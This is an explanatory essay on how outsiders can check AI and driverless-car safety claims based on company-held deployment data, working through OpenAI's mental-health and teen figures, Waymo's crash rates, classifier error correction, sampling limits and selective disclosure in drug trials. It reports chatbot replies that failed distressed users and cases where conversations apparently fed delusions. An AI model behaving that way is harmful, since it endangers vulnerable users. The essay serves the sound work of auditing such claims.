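# Independent verification of safety claims that rest on company-held deployment data

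## What deployment-data claims are and why outsiders cannot easily check them

Deployment data are a company's records of how its product behaves in real use. AI companies increasingly use these records to support safety claims, which are statements that a product causes little harm or that a safeguard reduces harm. The public sees the resulting percentages but rarely the records. Independent verification means that people the company does not control check such a claim, using evidence the company could not choose for them.

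Two claims from autumn 2026 show how much companies can differ in openness. On October 7, OpenAI published early findings on teenage users of ChatGPT in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports the company's claim that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Reuters took the figure as an attempt to show that the company's safeguards were working. But some chats would end within five minutes without a reminder, and the story gives no rate for comparable chats that didn't have one.

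The other claim comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On September 24 Waymo called its safety data "unequivocal" and said that over roughly 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had. Waymo also publishes its mileage for each city and a list of the crashes behind the figures, so outsiders can check its claim much more thoroughly than OpenAI's.

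### What the records contain

For a chatbot, the basic record is the conversation log, which shows what the user wrote, what the model wrote back, and when. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, far too many for people to read every conversation, so companies run classifiers, automated systems that label each conversation or message, for example as showing signs of suicidal planning. These labels are deployment data too, and a published share of "conversations about self-harm" may actually be the share that classifiers flagged. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from live traffic how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

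Companies also hold user reports, which depend on who chooses to complain. Internal experiments are often the most informative records. A company can show a break reminder to a random half of eligible users and compare them with the half who don't see it. This would supply the comparison missing from the Reuters story, but an outsider may never learn that such an experiment took place.

Companies also hold incident records, such as crash reports, account bans and referrals to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), but it gave no baseline for the number. Such a count could rise because of more dangerous users, more users overall, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

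Deployment data differ from benchmark testing, in which someone runs a model on a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers. Anyone with access to the model, the prompts and the scoring rule can repeat a benchmark, but nobody outside the company can repeat last month's traffic. Deployment data also record what happened when people used the model, rather than how it responds to prompts that a tester picked.

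In practice, the distinction is less clear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) observes that developers advertise safety results from internal testing without releasing evaluations that others could reproduce, so even pre-release tests are often repeatable only in principle. Some evaluations are also hybrids, such as the "Production Benchmarks" in OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT agent, a test set of long conversations that OpenAI describes as representative of production data. An outsider who received that set could rerun the test, but could not judge whether the conversations were representative without the logs.

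Announcements make it easy to confuse claims based on deployment data with claims based on internal evaluations. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports a drop that OpenAI measured in production traffic. OpenAI used internal evaluations to measure the improvement from a 2026 update that helps ChatGPT recognise harmful intent across several conversations. Both claims suggest that the model got safer, but checking them takes quite different evidence.

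A dispute over the teen version of ChatGPT shows the limits of testing a product without access to the company's records. On the day OpenAI released its teen figures, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported, based on more than a dozen test accounts, that the service often alerted parents late, or not at all, when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to Geo News, OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls became active, which can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. OpenAI's records could probably settle the matter if they include when each pair of accounts was linked and when each alert was sent, for real families as well as testers.

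### Why companies keep the records closed

Privacy is the best reason for companies to withhold deployment data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and they name relatives and colleagues who never consented. Deleting the account name does little when the text identifies the writer. Privacy is a strong argument against releasing transcripts, but a much weaker one against publishing aggregate statistics. The number of teen conversations in which a reminder appeared, or the error rate of a classifier, exposes no individual so long as the groups are large.

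Companies also have trade secrets and security to protect. A competitor with access to usage logs would learn which features keep customers, and an attacker who knew a classifier's exact threshold would learn which phrasings get past it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many safety-relevant details are "legitimately confidential". It concludes that publication alone cannot earn trust, and that outside auditors should see the confidential material under controlled terms, because other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". AI developers that give outsiders access today mostly do so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

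Companies' secrecy about deployment data is partly a choice, as the driverless-car industry shows. Federal rules have required companies to report crashes since 2021, but the federal database lacks the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo voluntarily shares its mileage, which allowed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to carry out an outside analysis, and that other companies do not. TechSpot, citing the news site Electrek, adds that Tesla heavily redacts its crash reports. Because these firms are in the same business and answer to the same regulator, Waymo's disclosure suggests that mileage does not have to stay secret.

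Legal exposure gives companies a serious reason to be wary of sharing deployment data. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed its platforms to addict children. In November, Oregon sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), and a campaign group says its research is helping the state's case. A company lawyer who reads that will regard any dataset given to a researcher as possible evidence in court. That fear is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with publishing reassuring figures from the same records, because a parent or a court can hardly tell whether a figure misled anyone without seeing the data behind it.

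The last reason for withholding data is reputation. Stanford HAI reports that few AI companies enable outside researchers to test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws, and that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or suspend researchers who report problems. The concern about reputation has some basis, because raw incident counts grow with use, and a company that publishes them may get bad headlines while a silent competitor gets none. But secrecy that only spares a company embarrassment does not help its users, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is refusing to share data for that reason or to protect privacy.

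Social media researchers once had better access to data than they do now. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, withdrew its free research API (application programming interface), which let programs request data in bulk. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, describes a growing gap in this "post-API" environment between the demand for independent evidence and the means of getting it, though Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a legal route to some non-public data. Chatbot use is harder still to study, because only the user and the company can see a conversation, while much of what people post on social media is public and can be collected without the platform's help.

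### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

An outsider who obtains the data can do three different things with them, and Waymo's claim is open enough to illustrate each.

Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the same result. Waymo lists the identification number of each federal crash report it used and the outcome categories it assigned to the crash. A researcher can download the list, count the injury crashes and divide by the miles. Waymo's published rates are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. The gap of 3.10, multiplied by 271.3 million miles, gives the 841 crashes in the announcement, and 3.10 divided by 3.77 gives the 82%. A full reproduction, starting from the individual reports, would catch a miscounted crash or a programming error, but not incorrect mileage or an unfair comparison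 with human drivers.

Reanalysis means analysing the same data again with the outsider's own definitions and methods. An outsider could start with the human rate of 3.77, which is partly an estimate. Police records miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo concedes that underreporting may vary from place to place. Without the correction, the human rate falls to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to about 74%. The exact headline figure therefore depends on a judgement about unreported crashes, but the reduction is large even if no correction is made. Reanalysis cannot find crashes that never entered the data.

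Replication means testing the same claim on new data. Waymo's figures cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. In August 2026 the company opened its service to everyone in Houston and Dallas, and crash rates from those cities would show whether the safety advantage holds on streets outside the original data. A failure would be hard to interpret, since the first result might be wrong or traffic in the new cities might differ. Success would be encouraging but would not prove the original calculations correct. If Waymo also supplied the new mileage and counted it in the same way, any fault in the counting would carry over.

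Writers use "replicate" and "reproduce" loosely. For example, Waymo says it relies on public data so that other researchers can "replicate the results", but repeating its count on the same crash reports is reproduction.

### Correct, complete and relevant

Anyone checking a deployment-data claim has to ask separately whether the company computed its figures correctly, whether the data are complete, and whether the figures support the claim, because a good answer to one question is very weak evidence about the others.

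Whether a figure was computed correctly is the easiest thing to check when the data are open. Outsiders cannot begin to check the break reminder figure, because "nearly half" comes without the number of conversations or the rule for deciding that a user took a break.

Completeness is harder to check because nobody can tell from the data alone what is missing. Waymo's crash count has an outside check, because federal rules require the company to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and the regulator can investigate inconsistencies. The federal database provides no such check on Waymo's mileage.

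Waymo also excludes some reported crashes from the comparison, such as those where nothing touched its vehicle, arguing that police data omit the equivalent human cases. It counts a crash as causing serious injury only after obtaining the police report, and otherwise marks it "unknown". This could matter because the published percentages imply only about 3 serious-injury crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. Three more would double Waymo's rate, though the reduction would still be about 90%.

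Chatbot data often covers only some of a company's products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers consumer plans and, as the company states, excludes the coding tool Codex and the enterprise and education products. A safety figure based on the same products would omit every student who uses ChatGPT through a school's account.

Correct and complete figures can still fail to support the claim a company bases on them. In its announcement, Waymo infers from 841 fewer crashes that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. This assumes that every Waymo mile replaced a mile by an average human driver, but some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz notes that analysts have pointed to the cars' confinement to pre-mapped urban roads. The evidence for a large reduction on those roads is strong, but it does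 not extend to driverless cars in general. Waymo's use of "unequivocal" also fits poorly with its acknowledgment, on its own methodology page, that no perfect comparison with human drivers exists. OpenAI's reminder figure has a more basic gap, because even a flawless count of teenagers who stopped within five minutes could not show that the reminder made them stop.

Researchers checking such a claim do best to start with its wording and restate it as something the data could prove false. The next steps are to look for results, periods or groups that the company may have left out, and to find out how much public sources, test accounts and users' own records can settle. The company's data is worth pursuing only after that, whether through a negotiated agreement, a legal right such as Article 40, an auditor with inside access, or an analysis that runs on the company's systems while the raw records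 stay there. Once they have access, researchers can check and reanalyse the data, then judge how strong a conclusion it supports. The order matters because access can take a long time to arrange, and a researcher who asks for "the data" before deciding what would count against the claim lets the company choose what to send.

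## Turning a company's claim into something that can be tested

Every published safety percentage results from a series of choices. The company decides which users to count (the population) and draws some of their conversations (the sample). A classifier or a human grader labels them, and the company turns the labels into a measure, compares it with a baseline and draws a conclusion. A mistake at any step carries through to the published percentage, and readers can't detect it from the percentage alone. To test the claim, an outsider has to find out what the company did at each step.

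OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a good example because it combines several kinds of figures and critics responded to it within days. On October 3 of that year, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. On October 27, it announced that the update had cut replies that fall short of its "desired behavior" by 65 to 80%. It also estimated how many users show signs of a crisis and gave results from two other kinds of tests.

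| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, as clinicians judged them | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant replies on a hard test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

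The live-traffic figures compare the update with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model, and rated just over 1,800 replies. An automated grader scored replies to more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each category.

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks before the figures came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had "mitigated" the mental-health problems of ChatGPT users and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler asked OpenAI to prove that it had mitigated the problems, objected that the new statistics lacked historical comparisons, and proposed regular public reports, perhaps quarterly. Three former federal officials at Georgetown Law complained in a commentary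 (2025) that OpenAI had not described its method in detail, had picked its own measures and had not committed to updating them.

Adler's objection needs qualifying, because OpenAI did publish a before-and-after comparison for ChatGPT's replies. But it published no such comparison for the share of users in crisis, so outsiders couldn't tell whether that share was rising or falling.

### What to ask at each link

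OpenAI's percentages are shares of the users active in a given week, but it doesn't say how many users that is. At the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), 0.15% would be 1.35 million people and 0.07% would be 630,000. The share over a year could be about the same as the weekly share if the same people show signs of crisis every week, or many times larger if different people do. An outsider needs to know the number of users behind each percentage, the dates, the countries and age groups covered, and which users the company excluded.

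Exclusions could matter a lot here. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a later study by OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. It used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it left out Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history), enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone who wants to write about suicide may well choose a Temporary Chat. OpenAI doesn't state whether its October 2025 figures have the same exclusions.

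It also gives no sample sizes for live traffic. If the 0.07% came from 7 users in a sample of 10,000, the true share could plausibly lie between 0.03% and 0.14%. If it came from 700 in a million, the range is about 0.065% to 0.075%. It also matters whether OpenAI sampled users, conversations or messages, because a random sample of messages gives the heaviest users the most weight. The 0.15% figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally, so dividing one by the other would not show how often a person in crisis raises the subject.

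The labels depend on written definitions, which OpenAI calls taxonomies. The Georgetown Law commentary points out that the company never explained why it chose these categories over others, such as substance abuse, or what standards the definitions follow. A researcher needs the full text of the definitions, the instructions OpenAI gave to any automated grader, and some examples that narrowly met or narrowly missed the definitions.

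Human graders need the same scrutiny. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That is hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies they approved. If two clinicians each approve half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 74% agreement, the middle of the reported range, is well above chance. If each approves 80%, chance agreement is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and 74% is only a little better. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be 0.48 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

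To check the agreement figure, an outside reviewer could ask for the individual ratings, with a code in place of each clinician's name. The reviewer could also ask whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, which OpenAI doesn't say. Some of the 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses and some rated models, but the company doesn't say whether the two groups overlapped. The agreement figure covers only the replies, so it isn't evidence that the classifier correctly identified which users were in crisis.

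OpenAI's headline claim is about the share of replies that don't fully comply with its own standard. Those replies could contain anything from dangerous advice to a clumsy sentence. The company also gives no absolute rates for live traffic. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves twenty times as many noncompliant replies.

A companion document from the same day, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), shows how much the measured improvement depends on the choice of standard. In the main announcement, compliance in hard self-harm conversations rises from 77% to 91%, so failures fall by about 61%. In the addendum, the share of replies free of disallowed content rises from 87% to 93% where users express an intent to harm themselves, and from 81% to 89% where they ask for instructions. Failures fall by less than half in both cases,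 probably because a reply can avoid everything OpenAI forbids and still fall short of what it wants, though readers have to infer this.

Fewer non-compliant replies might mean fewer people harmed, but OpenAI published nothing on what happened to the users. A New York Times investigation, excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Clinicians told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. This range is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for users showing signs of an emergency in a given week, because being prone to delusions is much more common. But it suggests that a count of emergencies could miss people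 whose beliefs a chatbot is slowly making worse.

### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

When a condition is rare, a classifier's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, comparing its system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. But it doesn't publish the error rates, and it doesn't say whether 0.15% is the raw share of flagged users or an estimate that already allows for errors.

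With the error rates, anyone could make the correction. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the true share of users in crisis is p. The flags then come from two groups. Real cases that the classifier catches make up p × sensitivity of all users, and ordinary users whom it flags by mistake make up (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The observed share is the sum of the two. Solving for p gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

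true prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning is a raw share of flags, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% (both figures invented for this example), the formula gives 0.0005 / 0.799, or about 0.063%. Among a million users, the classifier would flag 1,500. About 500 would be real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so only a third of the flags would be right. The classifier would also miss about 125 real cases.

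If the classifier's specificity were just 0.05 percentage points lower, at 99.85%, the estimate would fall to zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 1,500 flags. The published figure would then provide no information about prevalence, so the zero would not show that no ChatGPT user is suicidal.

The errors can also make the published figure too low. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.99%, the same 0.15% would imply a true share of about 0.28%, nearly double. So an outsider who knows only that the classifier is imperfect cannot tell whether OpenAI has overstated or understated the problem.

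The published figure sets a lower limit on specificity. False alarms cannot outnumber flags, so if 0.15% is the raw share, specificity must be at least about 99.85%. For psychosis and mania, where the observed share is 0.07%, it must be at least about 99.93%. If a company reported a specificity of 99.5% from a laboratory test and a raw prevalence of 0.07% from live traffic, at least one of those numbers would not apply to its real users.

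Improvements to a classifier can look like improvements in safety. If the true share in the example stays at 0.063% and the sensitivity at 80%, but the specificity rises from 99.9% to 99.95%, false alarms fall from about 1,000 per million users to about 500, and the observed share falls from 0.15% to 0.10%. A company could truthfully announce that the share of users flagged for suicidal planning had dropped by a third, even though the true share was the same. This is the main weakness in the proposal for quarterly reports. Adler is right that a single snapshot cannot show progress, but a series of snapshots can't either if the company keeps adjusting the classifier between them.

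Researchers should also check that the error rates apply to the same unit as the published figure. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 50,000. A person who sends 50 messages a week then has about a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged that week, and a person who sends 500 has about a 1% chance. An error rate that is excellent per message can therefore be poor per user, and the share of users flagged will rise if people just send more messages.

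Estimating the error rates requires human labels on random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Reviewers who label 1,000 flagged conversations can estimate the share of correct flags to within about three percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, only about one unflagged user in 8,000 is a real case, so reviewers could read the conversations of several thousand people and find no real cases. Sampling extra conversations that the classifier scored just below its threshold helps, as long as the results are then weighted to correct for the oversampling. The company has to supply the scores as well as the yes-or-no labels to make this possible.

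### How much it proves to find nothing

Even if reviewers read a large random sample and find no cases, the true rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if no event occurs in n independent observations, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

If the true rate is p, the chance that n cases contain no event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n when p is small, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, n cases would include at least one event more than 95% of the time.

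To rule out a rate of 0.01% or higher, reviewers need about 30,000 cases with no events. If they find one event, they need about 47,000 cases. If the grader catches only 80% of events, they need 37,500 cases with no detected events. The cases also have to be independent, which 30,000 messages from 500 people would not be. Even if the test succeeds, a rate just below 0.01% could still affect nearly 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users each week.

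The rule of three assumes that someone would notice a single event, which is often too generous. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody at OpenAI had listed. By the rule of three, finding none would put the rate of any one kind below about 0.0004%. The researchers chose a much more cautious threshold of about 0.003%. They assumed that their audit would detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. This approach suits outside auditors better than the rule of three alone, though it still assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have found in an earlier model.

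This kind of sampling cannot reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Comparing before and after

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the new model's effect from the effects of anything else that changed between the two dates. For OpenAI's 65 to 80% reductions, the grader could also have changed. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance, and says it refines them as part of the process. If a definition changed between the two measurements, some of the improvement may come from that change. The solution is to run the same grader, with the same instructions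 and threshold, on replies from both periods.

The mix of conversations can change too. Suppose a model gives bad replies in 20% of severe conversations and 2% of mild ones. If half of the conversations are severe, the overall rate is 11%. If the severe share drops to a fifth, the rate drops to 5.6%, a 49% reduction with no change in the model. Alongside the model update, OpenAI reports rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks. These changes could have caused such a shift. OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction for self-harm to the improved model and additional safeguards together.

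Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's traffic often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions explain some of the variation. A company that compared one week before a launch with one week after it could therefore easily find an improvement by luck.

One way to hold the mix fixed is to give both models the same conversations. Williams and colleagues took real conversations up to a user's message, discarded the old reply, and had the new model write another. The same unchanged grader then scored the replies. They compared how well this method and OpenAI's usual tests on hard prompts predicted what happened after release. In 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content rose by at least half or fell by at least a third, replaying ordinary conversations predicted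 the right direction 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, in which neither model gave an unsafe reply.

That result affects how to interpret the hard-test scores from October 2025. OpenAI built those tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A test made from one model's failures also favours the next model, which would score better even if it had as many weaknesses in different places. The rise from 27% to 92% on psychosis and mania is therefore weak evidence of how much replies improved in real use. The failure rate fell by 89% on that test, compared with 65% in live traffic and 39% in the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o. All three show improvement, so the update probably did make ChatGPT's replies better, but the amount is uncertain.

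Fixed prompts are limited because they show how a new model replies to conversations that people had with an old one. For emotional reliance, Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 harmful replies per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, down from the 12.6 measured under the previous model. The rate measured after release was 32.1. A test of single replies may miss dependence on a chatbot, which builds up over many exchanges, though the researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. Across all 20 categories, their forecasts did no better than assuming that no rate would change.

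Random assignment avoids these difficulties. The company gives the old model to one random group of users and the new model to another during the same weeks, so that the season, the news and the other safeguards affect both groups equally. The same frozen grader then scores both groups' conversations, and ideally clinicians check a sample without knowing which model wrote each reply. Because a model's reply affects what the user writes next, a classifier that reads the whole conversation may select different kinds of people in the two groups. It should select conversations only by what the user wrote before the model's first reply.

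Such an experiment would be small by OpenAI's standards. If 10% of the old model's replies in suicidal conversations were bad and the new model cut that to 3.5%, about 230 relevant conversations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 0.15% of users have such conversations each week, each group would need roughly 150,000 users, well under a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users. Leaving some people with a model that the company believes is worse raises an ethical objection. But companies often release updates gradually anyway, and they can randomize the order in which people get an update without slowing the overall release.

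OpenAI could then restate its claim as a prediction that the data might refute. Users would be randomly assigned to the two models during the same weeks, and clinicians who don't know which model wrote each reply would judge whether it was compliant, under definitions fixed in advance. OpenAI would predict that the new model's rate of non-compliant replies will be at least 50% lower. The claim fails if the reduction is only 20%, and it remains unproven if the margin of error is too wide to tell whether the reduction reaches 50%.

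### What OpenAI has published since

When the October figures came out, the technology newsletter Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, to show whether changes to the model had made the harms less prevalent. OpenAI's mental-health updates of February and May 2026 contained no new estimate of the share of users in crisis. The May update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gives no starting score. Since no score can exceed 100%, the starting score was at most 67%, so at least a third of the replies in that test had not counted as safe.

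OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses the same conversations for both models and forecasts that disallowed replies in the mental-health category will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. This is a better comparison than the one from October 2025, but OpenAI tested several categories without correcting for the number of tests. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. With ten categories, that threshold would produce one false positive on average even if nothing had changed.

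The figures also can't be used to establish a trend. Williams and colleagues measured about 0.005% for the same category with GPT-5.4, which would suggest a sixfold rise by GPT-5.5, but OpenAI warns that changes to its simulation make its new rates incomparable even with those in the previous system card. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated the warning about changing graders and datasets, and renamed the main measure "safe completion rate". Better measurement is a good reason to change a grader, but a company can run the old one alongside the new one for a few months so that outsiders can connect the two series.

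### The minimum to request

Raw counts and code are worth requesting even from a company that acts in good faith. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions before seeing the results, but later found that they had copied one rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their own method. They corrected and disclosed the error, which nobody outside OpenAI could have found from the percentages alone.

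Most items on the following list are documents and totals, which a company can supply without showing anyone a conversation. A researcher who can get only some of the items should start with the counts and the classifier's error rates, because the other figures mean little without them.

- The exact claim, with the product, model version and dates it covers, and the numerator and denominator of every percentage.
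- The number of users, conversations and messages in the population, and the size of each group that the company excluded.
- The sampling method, including whether the company drew users, conversations or messages, and any weights it applied.
- The full definitions and grader instructions, with the date of every change.
- The classifier's threshold, and its decisions set against human labels for random samples of flagged and unflagged cases. These should use the same unit as the published figure and give separate results for each major language and age group.
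- The individual human ratings, with names removed, and an account of who paid the raters and what they knew about the models.
- Weekly results for several months on each side of the change, all from one frozen grader, with margins of error.
- A log of other product changes in the same period, such as new routing rules or reminders.
- The plan and results of every randomised experiment on the safeguard, including any that the company stopped early.
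- The analysis code, and any plan that the company wrote before it saw the results.
- Controlled access to a random sample of conversations, which the outsider draws and labels without seeing the company's labels first.

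## How selective disclosure misleads and how to detect it

A company could supply every item on that list for one study and still mislead by withholding four others it ran. Selective disclosure means publishing some results, measures, periods or groups and withholding others, so that the published part misleads even if every figure in it is true. The best evidence on how much it misleads comes from medicine, where American regulators receive trial results that drug companies may never publish.

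### Unpublished studies

To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so the company can't hide the trial or change its main outcome afterwards. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison for four newer antidepressants and compares the results with those for the original 12.

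The FDA had judged 37 of the 74 older trials positive, according to the 2022 paper, whose count differs by one trial from the original. In a positive trial, the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome. Journals published 36 of these 37 trials. Of the other 37, journals reported only four in a way that matched the FDA's verdict, published 11 in articles that made them look positive, and never published the remaining 22. A doctor who relied on journals would have seen 47 apparent successes in 51 published trials, or 92%, when the true share was 50%.

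The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's files, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.41 in the journals, so the published average overstated the benefit by about a third. The overstatement varied a lot between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the FDA's figure was about 10% below the published one for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% below it for nefazodone.

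Reporting was better for the newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others, and the exaggeration fell to 0.05 standard deviations. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. These comparisons cover whether the drugs worked, not whether they were safe. But in separate work, the same group had found that journal reports of serious side effects in the older trials were often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information.

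### Switched outcomes and the problem of many measures

A company can also publish a study but change which result counts as the main one. Two of the newer trials, both of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, failed on their main outcome. The published article combined them and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, which produced a statistically significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the results in the FDA's files, the benefit was 0.10 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. The article did not report the two failures until the fifth page of its results section, and its summary left them out.

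Switching works because a study with many measures will usually produce at least one good result by luck. Suppose a safeguard has no effect and a company tests 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of appearing to improve. The chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the 5% includes apparent changes for the worse, as it does in most statistical tests, the chance of at least one false improvement is about 40%. Testing the same 20 measures separately in three age groups gives 60 comparisons, which raises the 64% to 95%.

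Measures taken from the same conversations tend to move together, which makes it less likely that at least one will pass by luck than if they were independent. An outsider can correct for the remaining chance only if they know how many measures the company tested. If it tested 20, for example, they can require each one to pass a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%.

When a company has data on millions of users, random error is tiny, so a result is less likely to be due to chance. But the company can still choose which real effects to report. For example, a break reminder might shorten each chat but also lead teenagers to open the app more often. Publishing only the first result would be accurate but misleading, and no statistical threshold would reveal the omission.

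### Chosen cut-off dates and subgroups

Merck's VIGOR trial is the best-known example of a cut-off date that affected a safety result. The trial compared the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Its main purpose was to test whether rofecoxib caused fewer stomach and bowel problems, and it did. In their 2000 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Bombardier and colleagues counted those problems for about a month longer than they counted heart attacks. They reported 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks after the earlier cut-off, and including them would have made the count 20 against 4.

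With the three missing cases included, the data also no longer supported the article's suggestion that the extra risk fell mainly on a small group of patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. In December 2005, a year after Merck withdrew the drug, the journal's editors published an expression of concern, noting that some of the authors had known about the three cases months before publication. The researchers replied that they had set the cut-off in advance and kept to it. That answers the accusation that they picked the date after seeing the results, but it doesn't justify counting a drug's benefits for longer than its harms.

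Companies with deployment data can choose which dates to compare far more freely than drug companies can. With 12 weeks of data on each side of a product launch, a company could choose from 144 pairs of one week before and one week after. Because rates of misbehaviour vary from week to week, some of those pairs would show an improvement even if the launch changed nothing. Stopping an experiment at a convenient moment has a similar effect. If a company tests for a difference after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, its false-positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%.

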